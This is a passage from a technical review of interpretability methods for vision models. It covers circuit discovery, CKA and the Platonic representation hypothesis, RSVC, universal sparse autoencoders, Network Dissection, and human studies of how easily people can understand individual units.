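where $r_u(x)$ is the contribution of component $u$ on the original photograph and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ is its contribution when the zebra is gone. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Vi-CD goes through the edges in turn, sets each switch to 0 and measures how much the "zebra" score changes relative to other classes. If the change is small, the edge stays out.

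Suppose that three edges lead straight to the "zebra" score:

| Edge | With the zebra | Without the zebra | Loss if cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the algorithm may lower the score by up to 0.2 for each edge it removes, it keeps only A, and the score falls from 4.2 to 4.1. Edge B contributes a lot, perhaps because it responds to grassland, but it contributes almost as much in the photograph without the zebra. The circuit therefore explains the difference between the two photographs and leaves out the background's contribution. Comparing two models' zebra circuits may not show that one model relies on grassland more than the other.

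The last step is to check whether the circuit is faithful, meaning the model performs the task nearly as well when only the circuit's edges carry information about the zebra. The researchers measure performance by classification accuracy, because a circuit would pass too easily if they judged it by the score they used to choose its edges.

They ran Vi-CD on a supervised Base ViT and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Vi-CD found faithful circuits with as few as a tenth of the edges that earlier methods needed. For comparison, they adapted two faster methods from language models that use gradients to estimate each edge's importance. They did this with ViTPrisma, a software library for interpreting vision transformers.

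They also looked for the circuits behind typographic attacks, in which a word written on an image makes CLIP choose the wrong class. Suppressing the attack's direction in the activations along such a circuit helped CLIP resist the attack. This is stronger evidence than faithfulness alone, because it shows that intervening on the circuit can change the model's behaviour predictably.

But Vi-CD doesn't yet test universality. Although it can find a zebra circuit in both transformers, a given head in one has no natural counterpart in the other. Each node is also a whole head or feed-forward block, and a block contains thousands of units, so a person could know the entire circuit without knowing what any part of it represents. Transcoders, small networks that imitate a feed-forward block using a few active features at a time, could help by letting researchers draw edges between features instead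 of blocks.

### What would a circuit-level measure of interpretability be?

One candidate is the smallest number of edges that preserves a behaviour. If $M(E)$ is the model's accuracy with all its edges and $M(E_C)$ is its accuracy with only the circuit $E_C$, the measure is

$$n_\epsilon = \min \big\{ |E_C| : M(E) - M(E_C) \le \epsilon \big\}$$

for a fixed tolerance $\epsilon$. If this number fell from one generation of models to the next, there would be less wiring to study for each behaviour. In practice, an algorithm that tests edges one by one finds a small circuit but not necessarily the smallest, so the result is an upper limit.

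The count also depends on the definition of an edge. Two consecutive 512-channel layers in VGG-16 have 262,144 channel-to-channel connections between them, over a hundred times as many as Vi-CD considers in the whole Base ViT. Percentages don't solve this, because 5% of the connections between blocks and 5% of the connections between channels involve very different amounts of computation. Edge counts are therefore most useful for comparing models of the same design on photographs that all of them classify correctly.

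Redundancy can also cause the algorithm to miss parts of a model. If a model has two paths and either one is enough to recognise a zebra, cutting one changes little, so the algorithm removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit is small and faithful, but it leaves out one of the two paths. This could bias comparisons between models, since Jiang and colleagues found that some models, such as distilled transformers, can often rely on any of several small sets of image patches. Such models might get low edge counts because the algorithm removes their redundant paths, even if their complete wiring is harder to understand.

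A second candidate is the share of a model that people can explain. Olah estimated in 2020 that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Such estimates for a whole network are rare, and this one depends on the researchers' judgement and on how long they had studied the network, so a newer network would score zero until someone studied it. A better test would be to replace the explained parts with hand-set weights, as in the curve circuit, and measure how much of the network's accuracy remains. Researchers would also need to spend the same effort on each model.

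Stability is a third candidate. If a circuit changes whenever someone picks different zebra photographs, it is weak evidence about the model. According to Żukowska and colleagues, the method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that limited changes to the dataset will not alter the decision to include a unit in a circuit.

The simplest test of universality is to train the same architecture on the same data several times, from different random starting weights (seeds), and check whether the same circuits form. If circuits differ between seeds, researchers can't attribute a difference between a 2014 network and a 2025 one to progress. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors form repeatedly in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch, but they reported only the features, not the wiring. Comparing the wiring requires first matching features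 between runs, because the same feature can appear in different units.

Vision researchers could copy the design of *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), which compares three types of circuit in two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Attention design mattered more to the circuits than the number of parameters. Models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computations, had much more concentrated and stable circuits than models of similar size with standard attention. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the circuits for recalling facts collapsed to a single bottleneck above a certain size.

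The two families also differ in their training data and other details, so attention may not explain the whole difference. A vision study could isolate the effect of attention by training transformers on the same images with each kind of attention, at several sizes and with several seeds, and running the same circuit search on all of them. Żukowska and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because they weren't testing attention design and their two transformers differ in training data and training signal.

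## Which concepts do two models share, and which does only one have?

To compare the wiring of two models, a researcher first has to know which of their features correspond. Many studies skip this step and compare whole representations, which gives a single number for how similar two layers are but doesn't identify what they have in common.

### One number for two layers

The dominant measure of this kind is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used it to compare ViTs with ResNets. The calculation starts with $m$ photographs and two layers. Each layer gives a table with one row per photograph and one column per unit, $X$ for the first layer and $Y$ for the second. The matrix $K = XX^\top$ then has one entry for each pair of photographs, which is large when the first layer represents the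 two similarly, and $L = YY^\top$ does the same for the second layer. Let $K'$ and $L'$ be these matrices after centring, which makes every row and column average zero. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{vec}(K')\cdot\mathrm{vec}(L')}{(m-1)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

Here "vec" writes a matrix as one long list, so HSIC multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. CKA is 1 when the two layers give every pair of photographs the same similarity, up to a common scale, and 0 when no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. The layers can have different numbers of units, and reordering the units or rotating the whole representation doesn't change CKA.

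Raghu and colleagues found that the layers of a ViT resemble each other from bottom to top, whereas a ResNet's early and late layers differ considerably. The lower half of the ResNet resembled about the lowest quarter of the ViT, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The last third of the ViT was less similar to every ResNet layer, probably because those layers mainly work on the class token.

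Early access to distant parts of the image accounts for some of the difference between ViTs and ResNets. In a ViT's first block, some attention heads draw mostly on nearby patches and others on the whole image. The further a group of heads reached, the less its output resembled the ResNet's early layers. Large ViTs had heads that draw mostly on nearby patches only when they trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. The similarity between a ViT's own layers depends on the connections that carry each token forward unchanged. In ViTs trained without these connections in one block, the layers before that block had little in common with the layers after it.

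CKA does not show which features two models share and which only one has. Suppose eight photographs cover every combination of a wheel, a cat's ear and a brick wall being present or absent. Model A has features for wheels and ears, model B for wheels and bricks, and model C for ears and bricks, all equally strong. Any two models share one of their two features, and their CKA is 0.5 regardless of which feature they share. If wheel activations become three times as large in A and B, the CKA between them rises to 0.99, although B still has no feature for ears.

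CKA also can't show which of two models is easier to interpret. Suppose one model has one unit that responds to wheels and another that responds to ears, while a second model has the same two features rotated by 45 degrees, so that each unit responds to a mixture of both. CKA between the models is exactly 1, but someone looking at single units would understand only the first model.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

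*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

Huh and colleagues mainly measure similarity by mutual nearest neighbours. For each photograph, they list the $k$ photographs closest to it in each of two models and calculate the share that appears in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a varied benchmark had representations more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, even though the language models had never trained on images.

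The highest alignment score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning the two shared about 1.6 of each picture's ten nearest neighbours on average. That is well above chance, since two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on a set of 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

They suggest that convergence happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which leaves general-purpose models less room to differ. Larger models may also get closer to whatever representation is best, and deep networks seem to be biased towards simple solutions. They also mention that models may converge because researchers often set out to build systems that imitate people and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

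*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 studies that limit the hypothesis. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that image and text models seem to align only if the images and texts share enough information. Kumar and colleagues found that networks can behave alike and still have very different representations.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that CKA rises with the number of units per layer, even for two sets of random numbers. Researchers also tend to report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Bigger models can therefore look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

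To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's photographs so that they no longer match the other's, and repeat the whole analysis many times. They find the score $c$ that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescale the real score $s$ to $(s-c)/(1-c)$, or to zero if $s$ is below $c$. For example, if $c$ is 0.4, an $s$ of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which pictures are neighbours but not on how far apart those pictures are.

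*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extends this result beyond close neighbours. For each model, it links all the pictures into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then counts how many connections two models share. This overlap also increased with model size after the correction. The paper then gives each shared connection less weight if its length differs between the models. At a setting where a 1% difference in length cuts the weight to 37%, only about 6% of the original alignment remained.

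Comparing untrained networks is another useful check. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, randomly initialised networks had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. If vision models behave the same way, two models could score highly just because they have similar designs. Reports of a high CKA between two vision models should therefore include the score for untrained copies.

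*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models overwhelming but notes that researchers still don't agree on what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations instead of a shared reality.

### Would convergence help people understand the models?

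These measures compare models with each other and involve no human judgment, so two models can score as very similar even if nobody can name the features they share. For example, if every good vision model developed DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features, the models would become more alike, but the features would be just as hard to guess from a heatmap.

Convergence would still be useful, because an explanation of one model could apply to others. It would also make models easier to understand if the shared features tended to be the ones people recognise. Mahner and colleagues tested this with 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of objects.

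For each model, the researchers computed the similarity of every pair of photographs in the layer just before the output. They then factorised these similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a score of zero or more. They matched dimensions one to one between models and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Crowd workers looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared an object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither.

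The workers found nothing in common in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones, most of which represented kinds of object. So the features that models share seem much easier for people to recognise. However, some rarely shared dimensions may be unreadable because the factorisation extracted them badly, and the method can't recover features in superposition.

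Two other results are less encouraging. The dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its similarities as the widely shared ones did, so someone who understood only the shared dimensions would miss much of the representation. A model's average level of sharing also barely correlated with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08). On this evidence, better models don't have more of the shared, readable dimensions. Huh and colleagues found more similarity among better models, but they measured similarity and ability differently.

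### Rosetta Neurons

To find features that vision models share, Dravid and colleagues matched the models' units directly in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023). They generated 1,600 images and recorded where in each image every unit was active, both in the image generator and in several other vision models. Two units in different models match if each is among the five units in its own model whose activation maps correlate most closely with the other's. A Rosetta Neuron is a set of units, one from each model, that all match the same unit in the generator.

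If a unit in an image generator, one in ResNet-50 and one in CLIP are all active on the same parts of the same images, such as bicycle wheels, the three form a Rosetta Neuron, and the generator can be used to show what they respond to. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the same approach to find units that image generators share with OpenCLIP models of similar size, from the Base version up to much larger ones.

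Matching individual units can find features that models share, but it can't reliably show that a model lacks a feature, because one spread over several units, like InceptionV1's missing curve detectors, may have no match. A feature that the generator lacks also can't become a Rosetta Neuron, however many other models have it.

### RSVC: predicting one model's features from another's activations

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RSVC, a method that can identify features that one model has and another lacks. In the paper, a concept is any extracted feature, whether or not a person can name it.

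RSVC handles one class at a time, such as "barbell". It takes photographs that a model assigns to the class, cuts each into 16 patches, enlarges the patches and runs them through the model as separate images. This gives a table of activations $A_1$, with one row per patch. The next step is to factorise the table:

$$A_1 \approx U_1 W_1$$

Each of the ten rows of $W_1$ is a direction that serves as one feature, and $U_1$ gives the strength of each feature in each patch. The second model has its own $U_2$ and $W_2$. The researchers then calculate both models' feature strengths on the same combined set of patches.

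RSVC doesn't try to pair up the two lists of features. One model might have a single feature for a dog's ears and snout while the other has two separate ones, and neither of the two would match well even though both models encode the same information. RSVC instead tries to predict each feature of the first model from *all* the activations of the second, using a linear regression:

$$\min_{W_{2\to1}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(A_2 W_{2\to1} - U_1\big)_i^2 + \lambda \lVert W_{2\to1}\rVert_1$$

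The last term favors regression solutions that use only a few units. A feature's similarity score is the correlation between its real and predicted strengths on new photographs.

Here is an invented example with four patches and a feature for hands lifting a barbell:

| Patch | Real strength in model 1 | Predicted from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands lifting a barbell | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weight plates on the floor | 0.1 | 0.5 |
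| Empty gym | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Person standing | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correlation is 0.52, but the errors are more informative than this score. The prediction is too low for hands on the bar and too high for plates and gym equipment, so the second model seems able to detect a gym but not the act of lifting. RSVC therefore shows people the patches with the largest errors in each direction, as well as those that activate the feature most.

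The last step, a replacement test, checks whether the difference affects the first model's decisions. The researchers replace one feature's actual strengths with those predicted from the second model, leave the other nine features unchanged, multiply by $W_1$ to rebuild the activations, and pass these to the first model's classifier. They compare the result with a baseline that uses strengths predicted from the first model's own activations. If the strengths predicted from the second model change the output much more than the baseline does, the first model relies on something that the regression couldn't recover from the second.

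### What RSVC found

Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained two ResNet-18 networks to recognise bird species and added a small pink square to some of the photographs. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, a kind of duck, which made it a useful clue. For the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it didn't help to tell them apart. RSVC found a pink-square feature in the first network and gave it a similarity of about zero to the second. Two other eider features, for the bird's black and white pattern and for water, still had high similarity. This is good evidence that the method can isolate one missing feature, at least if the feature is as obvious as a pink square.

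They then compared four pairs of ordinary models. DINO here is the original 2021 version, and MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

| Pair | Accuracy | A feature that only one seems to have |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% (ImageNet) | Volleyball players with their hands near the net (ResNet-50) |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | 79.8% and 81.3% (ImageNet) | Hands lifting a barbell (ResNet-50) |
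| ViT-S and ViT-L | 81.3% and 85.8% (ImageNet) | Whales floating level with the surface (ViT-L) |
| DINO and MAE | Both 71.2% (birds) | A blue jay's tail (DINO) |

In every pair, most features had a similarity above 0.6. Features that had low similarity but were important to the model's decisions were uncommon, and the DINO and MAE pair had none. The differences between models came mostly from features of medium similarity and medium importance. Among important features, the less similar ones changed the model's output more in the replacement tests.

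The clearest example is a ResNet-50 feature that responds to hands or arms lifting a barbell. When the researchers tried to predict it from ViT-S, the predictions were too high for weight plates and other equipment and too low for people around the equipment. They also gave the image collages to ChatGPT-4o, which described the difference in much the same way. ResNet-50 is the older design and slightly less accurate overall, but it has a readable feature that ViT-S lacks. ViT-S, in turn, has a feature for strawberries mixed with other fruit, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it from ResNet-50 at all.

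The regression is linear and used only the class token from the last layer, so ViT-S may still encode hands lifting a barbell in its patch tokens or in some non-linear form. The difference between the models may also come from their training data rather than their architecture, because this ViT-S first trained on a larger version of ImageNet than ResNet-50 did.

Kondapaneni and colleagues varied how ResNet-18 was trained to see how much such differences depend on training. Two networks trained on the same bird photographs from different random starting weights had very similar features. Leaving out 169 classes of waterbirds only slightly increased the number of dissimilar features, but adding photographs of cars increased it much more, in both directions of comparison. A network pretrained on ImageNet differed the most. RSVC therefore seems to detect real differences between networks, although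 people struggled to describe the difference for many dissimilar features.

The apparent gap between two models depends partly on how many features are extracted per class. When the researchers used 20 instead of ten, the number of dissimilar features grew disproportionately. The factorisation also fits some models less well than others, and a feature may look unique only because it was badly extracted.

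### Universal sparse autoencoders

RSVC extracts features from each model separately and compares them afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one system on several models at once. A universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) is an SAE with a separate encoder and decoder for each model and one shared list of codes. If code 500 stands for wheels, each model's encoder has to activate code 500 when that model's activations indicate a wheel, and its decoder turns the code back into that model's direction for wheels.

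Let $A^{(i)}$ be the activations of model $i$, with one row per image patch. Its encoder computes the shared codes $Z$, and the decoder $D^{(j)}$ of any model $j$ then tries to rebuild that model's activations from them:

$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b_{pre}^{(i)})\big), \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}$$

At each training step, the algorithm picks one model at random as the source and adds up the reconstruction errors for all $M$ models:

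$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \rVert_F$$

It then updates the source model's encoder and decoder. When DINOv2 is the source, its codes have to contain enough information to rebuild the other models' activations on the same patches.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE with 6,144 codes on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT, using ImageNet photographs. They dropped the class tokens, because SigLIP has none, and aligned DINOv2's patches with those of the other two. The reconstructions accounted for 77% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in the ViT's. Separate SAEs averaged about 80% for DINOv2 and 70% for the other two, so the shared codes lose some detail. Codes from one model also predicted the activations of the others better than a simple average would, so the models must share at least some information.

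### How evenly do the models use a feature?

A feature fires in a model when its code exceeds a threshold. Let $p_i$ be the share of a feature's firings that occur in model $i$. Firing entropy measures how evenly the firings are spread:

$$\mathrm{FE} = \frac{p_1 \log (1/p_1) + \dots + p_M \log (1/p_M)}{\log M}$$

A model in which the feature never fires adds zero to the sum. With three models, some possible values are:

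| Firings in each model | Firing entropy |
|---|---|
| 300, 300, 300 | 1 |
| 450, 450, 0 | 0.63 |
| 280, 10, 10 | 0.265 |
| 900, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the shares are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. Their entropy is 0.291, and dividing it by log 3 (1.099) gives 0.265.

More than 1,000 of the USAE's features had an entropy at or near 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, which is about the value for a feature that two of the three models use equally. Few features were below 0.2.

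A feature that fires 300 times in each model has an entropy of 1 even if it fires on completely different patches in each. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also count co-fires, the patches on which a feature fires in all three models, and divide that number by the feature's total firings in one model. If a feature fires on 300 patches in DINOv2 and 90 of these are co-fires, its co-firing proportion for DINOv2 is 0.3.

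For roughly the top 100 features, the proportion of firings shared by all three models was between 0.5 and 0.8. Overall, it was 0.344 for SigLIP, 0.326 for the ViT and 0.266 for DINOv2. Each feature has the same number of co-fires in all three models, so a low proportion for DINOv2 means that features often fire there without firing in both of the others. Even in SigLIP and the ViT, around two thirds of firings were not shared by all three models, which is much less agreement than the entropies alone suggest.

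### Are shared features the important ones?

Thasarathan and colleagues measured a feature's importance by its energy, which they calculated by multiplying its direction by its average activation and squaring the length of the result. Energy had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of co-fires, rising to 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 co-fires. They conclude that the most important features are also the most universal.

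Some of this correlation is probably due to how often features fire. A feature that fires often tends to have a higher average activation, and therefore more energy, and has more chances to co-fire. A feature for "blue" could have high energy and co-fire often just because many photographs contain blue. Comparing energy with the co-firing proportion would reduce this problem.

Mahner and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how widely models share a dimension and how much it contributes to a model's similarities. They extracted the dimensions from each model separately, so their method didn't favour shared ones. They also used far fewer dimensions per model and a different definition of importance, so their result doesn't directly contradict the USAE result. Still, the USAE doesn't provide good enough evidence that shared features matter most.

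### What only DINOv2 or SigLIP seems to have

Features with low firing entropy may be unique to one model. In DINOv2, several of these respond to perspective and depth. Some fire along lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and others on scenes viewed at an angle from the left or right. One fires on groups of objects at different distances and another on ground that slopes uphill. Other features respond to the top faces of boxes, the corners of box-like objects and the brims of domes.

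Thasarathan and colleagues link these features to DINOv2's training on different crops and hidden patches. Knowing how surfaces recede would plausibly help with both, but this explanation is untested because the three models also differ in their training data.

SigLIP's candidates respond to both pictures and writing. One responds to star shapes and the word "star", and another to musical instruments and printed musical notes. This makes sense because SigLIP learned by matching images to captions.

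People can describe most of these examples quite easily, so a feature doesn't have to be shared to be readable. But the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves and chose which features to show. When Mahner and colleagues had crowd workers judge a broad sample of dimensions, the workers found most of the model-specific ones unreadable.

### Coordinated activation maximisation

Because the models share codes, a researcher can synthesise an image of the same feature for each one. Thasarathan and colleagues call this coordinated activation maximisation. They pick one code and, for each model, use MACO to optimise an image that activates the code as strongly as possible in that model. The code number determines which images are paired, whereas visitors to OpenAI Microscope chose which units to compare.

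In the synthetic pictures for simple features such as curves and crosses, the shapes were much larger for DINOv2 than for the other two models. Photographs support this for curves, since DINOv2's feature responded more strongly to larger curves. For a feature that fires on brown grass, some models' synthetic pictures included birds, which suggests that animals also contribute to it. A difference that appears only in the synthetic pictures would be weaker evidence than one that photographs also support.

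### Joint training favours shared features

Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that training a USAE favours features that all the models represent well, because these reduce the total error most. This means a USAE isn't a neutral way to count the features that models share.

An example with three models shows the size of this advantage. Each model is the source in about a third of the training steps, and the loss always includes all three reconstructions, so there are nine combinations of source and target. A feature that all three models have can reduce the error in all nine, while a feature that only DINOv2 has can help only when DINOv2 is both source and target, because the other encoders can't detect it and it doesn't help reconstruct the other models' activations. To be included in the dictionary, it would need to be far more useful to DINOv2 than a typical shared feature is. The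 scarcity of low-entropy features is therefore weak evidence of how many unique features the models have.

Thasarathan and colleagues measured how much joint training changes the dictionary by pairing each USAE feature with a feature from an SAE trained separately on the same model. They counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity of the two directions was above 0.5. They found matches for 38% of features in the ViT, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP. Random directions produced no matches. The 1,000 features that co-fired most matched more closely, with an average similarity of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP.

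Thasarathan and colleagues take the unmatched features as a sign that joint training finds shared features that separate training misses. Some of these features could instead be compromises, directions that fit all three models tolerably but none of them well. Part of the mismatch may also be unrelated to joint training, since two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on DINOv2 would show how much of the mismatch arises this way.

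RSVC doesn't have this bias, because it extracts each model's features before comparing the models. A researcher could combine the two methods by taking a feature from a separate SAE for DINOv2, trying to predict its activations from SigLIP's patch tokens, and calling the feature unique only if the prediction fails. This would catch features that a USAE had no room for, and reject supposedly unique features that SigLIP encodes in a form the USAE's encoder missed.

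More recent methods mostly try to make the alignment tighter. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SPARC (2026) forces every model to activate the same codes for the same input. It objects that USAE and SPARC align features only by their position in the list, while each model keeps its own version of every feature. But forcing models to activate the same codes makes it even harder to find where they differ. This is a serious drawback when comparing an older model with a newer one, because the researcher may be looking for a feature that only the newer one has.

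## Did vision models become easier to understand between 2012 and 2023?

Two models can share most of their features and still both be hard to understand. To compare how easy different generations of models are to understand, researchers need a score for each model, and three large studies have tried to provide one. The first, from 2017, found that networks became more interpretable between AlexNet and ResNet. The other two, from 2023 and 2024, found no improvement after GoogLeNet, but a control experiment in 2026 showed that the task they both used favours some models over others.

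### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether each unit is active in the same parts of an image as something people have a word for. They merged several collections of labelled images into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, Broden records exactly which pixels show them.

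The method first finds a threshold for each unit $k$ that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is the set of marked pixels in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels with the label $c$, the unit's score for that concept is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

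This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 if the unit is active on exactly the labelled pixels and 0 if the two never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, only the one with the highest IoU counts. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten dog detectors count the same as one.

As an invented example, take three photographs of 2,000 pixels each, which allow a unit 30 active pixels in total:

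| Photograph | "Wheel" pixels | Active pixels | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Car | 30 | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| Clock | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 18 | 62 |

The IoU for "wheel" is 18/62, or 0.29. Suppose the label "bicycle" covers 60 pixels of the first photograph, including 14 where the unit is active. The IoU for "bicycle" is then 14/76, or 0.18, so the method labels the unit a wheel detector.

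The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low, but Bau and colleagues found that changing it altered the number of detectors and not the order of the networks. Each unit counts as active on a fixed 0.5% of pixels. If a colour fills more than an eighth of all pixels, even a perfect detector for it covers too little of the colour to reach an IoU of 0.04.

To check the labels, the researchers showed crowd workers the image regions that most activated each AlexNet unit and asked whether the unit's label described most of them. For units in the last convolutional layer that people could make sense of, the workers accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human-written ones. The method is therefore much better at naming objects than at naming the simple patterns in early layers.

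### Which networks had the most detectors?

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of four networks. ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) added DenseNet-161, which ranked between ResNet-152 and VGG-16. Deeper networks tended to have more unique detectors, but VGG-16 had more than the deeper GoogLeNet, and ResNet-152 had more than the slightly deeper DenseNet-161.

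But the layers differ in size. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, VGG's has 512 and ResNet-152's has 2,048, so ResNet has eight times as many chances as AlexNet to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. They preferred the plain count because it shows how many different concepts a layer covers. The ratio is also unfair to wide layers, since a second dog detector lowers it.

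In one experiment, researchers removed AlexNet's dense layers and tripled its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. The wider network classified scenes about as well as the original but had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. So extra width can increase the number of unique detectors without improving the model, though it probably doesn't explain ResNet's whole lead.

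The training task also mattered. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising the things in it. AlexNets trained without labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. An AlexNet trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since it never saw colour in its input. A ResNet-18 trained to write captions did develop many object detectors. These tasks were distant forerunners of the ones used to train DINO and CLIP, and were much weaker, so we can infer little about today's models from these results.

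The most lasting result came from an experiment in which Bau and colleagues multiplied the activations of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix, making each new unit a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that individual units detected fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotated representation and to 51.9% with the original.

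Single units of a trained network are therefore easier to name than arbitrary directions, at least in AlexNet. The experiment also shows that two networks can classify equally well while one has five times as many readable units, so accuracy doesn't measure interpretability. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet slightly improved its accuracy but substantially reduced its number of detectors. This may be because batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its representation during training, though ResNet also uses it and still came first.

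Network Dissection's main limit is its vocabulary. It doesn't count a unit as interpretable if the unit responds to something outside Broden, even if a person could easily describe it. People described one AlexNet unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". Broden's categories also have no obvious place for a curve at a particular angle, so the method might not count InceptionV1's curve detectors, which are some of the best-understood units in any network. The method measures how many of a fixed list of concepts a layer covers, which is only part of how well people can understand the layer.

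### The nine-model human study

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested people directly, which removed the need for a vocabulary. They used the same forced-choice task that Borowski and colleagues had used on GoogLeNet. Each trial shows nine examples that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and the person picks which of two new photographs, called queries, activates the unit more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the standard version, one query is among the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most strongly, and the other is among those that activate it most weakly.

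They chose nine models to vary one thing at a time, as far as possible:

- GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 are convolutional networks of different depth and width.
- ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32 represent newer designs.
- CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 show the effect of training on 400 million captioned images.
- A "robust" ResNet-50 had learned to resist adversarial examples.

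For each model, the researchers picked a layer at random and then a unit within it. Convolutional networks have more units in their later layers, so sampling from all units at once would have selected mostly late ones. They tested 84 units per model with 30 people per unit. The main experiment and its variations covered 767 units and produced 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 came from participants who passed every quality check. Zimmermann and colleagues released all the responses, including those from participants who failed a check, as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability.

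With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and ViT scored lower. Most differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant. The study was designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points, the smallest the researchers thought would matter in practice, so it could have missed smaller improvements.

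ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% across the models but was unrelated to the photograph scores. Models whose decisions were more like people's didn't have more understandable units either. This counts against the hope that human-like decisions come from human-like features, although nine models are too few to rule out a weak connection.

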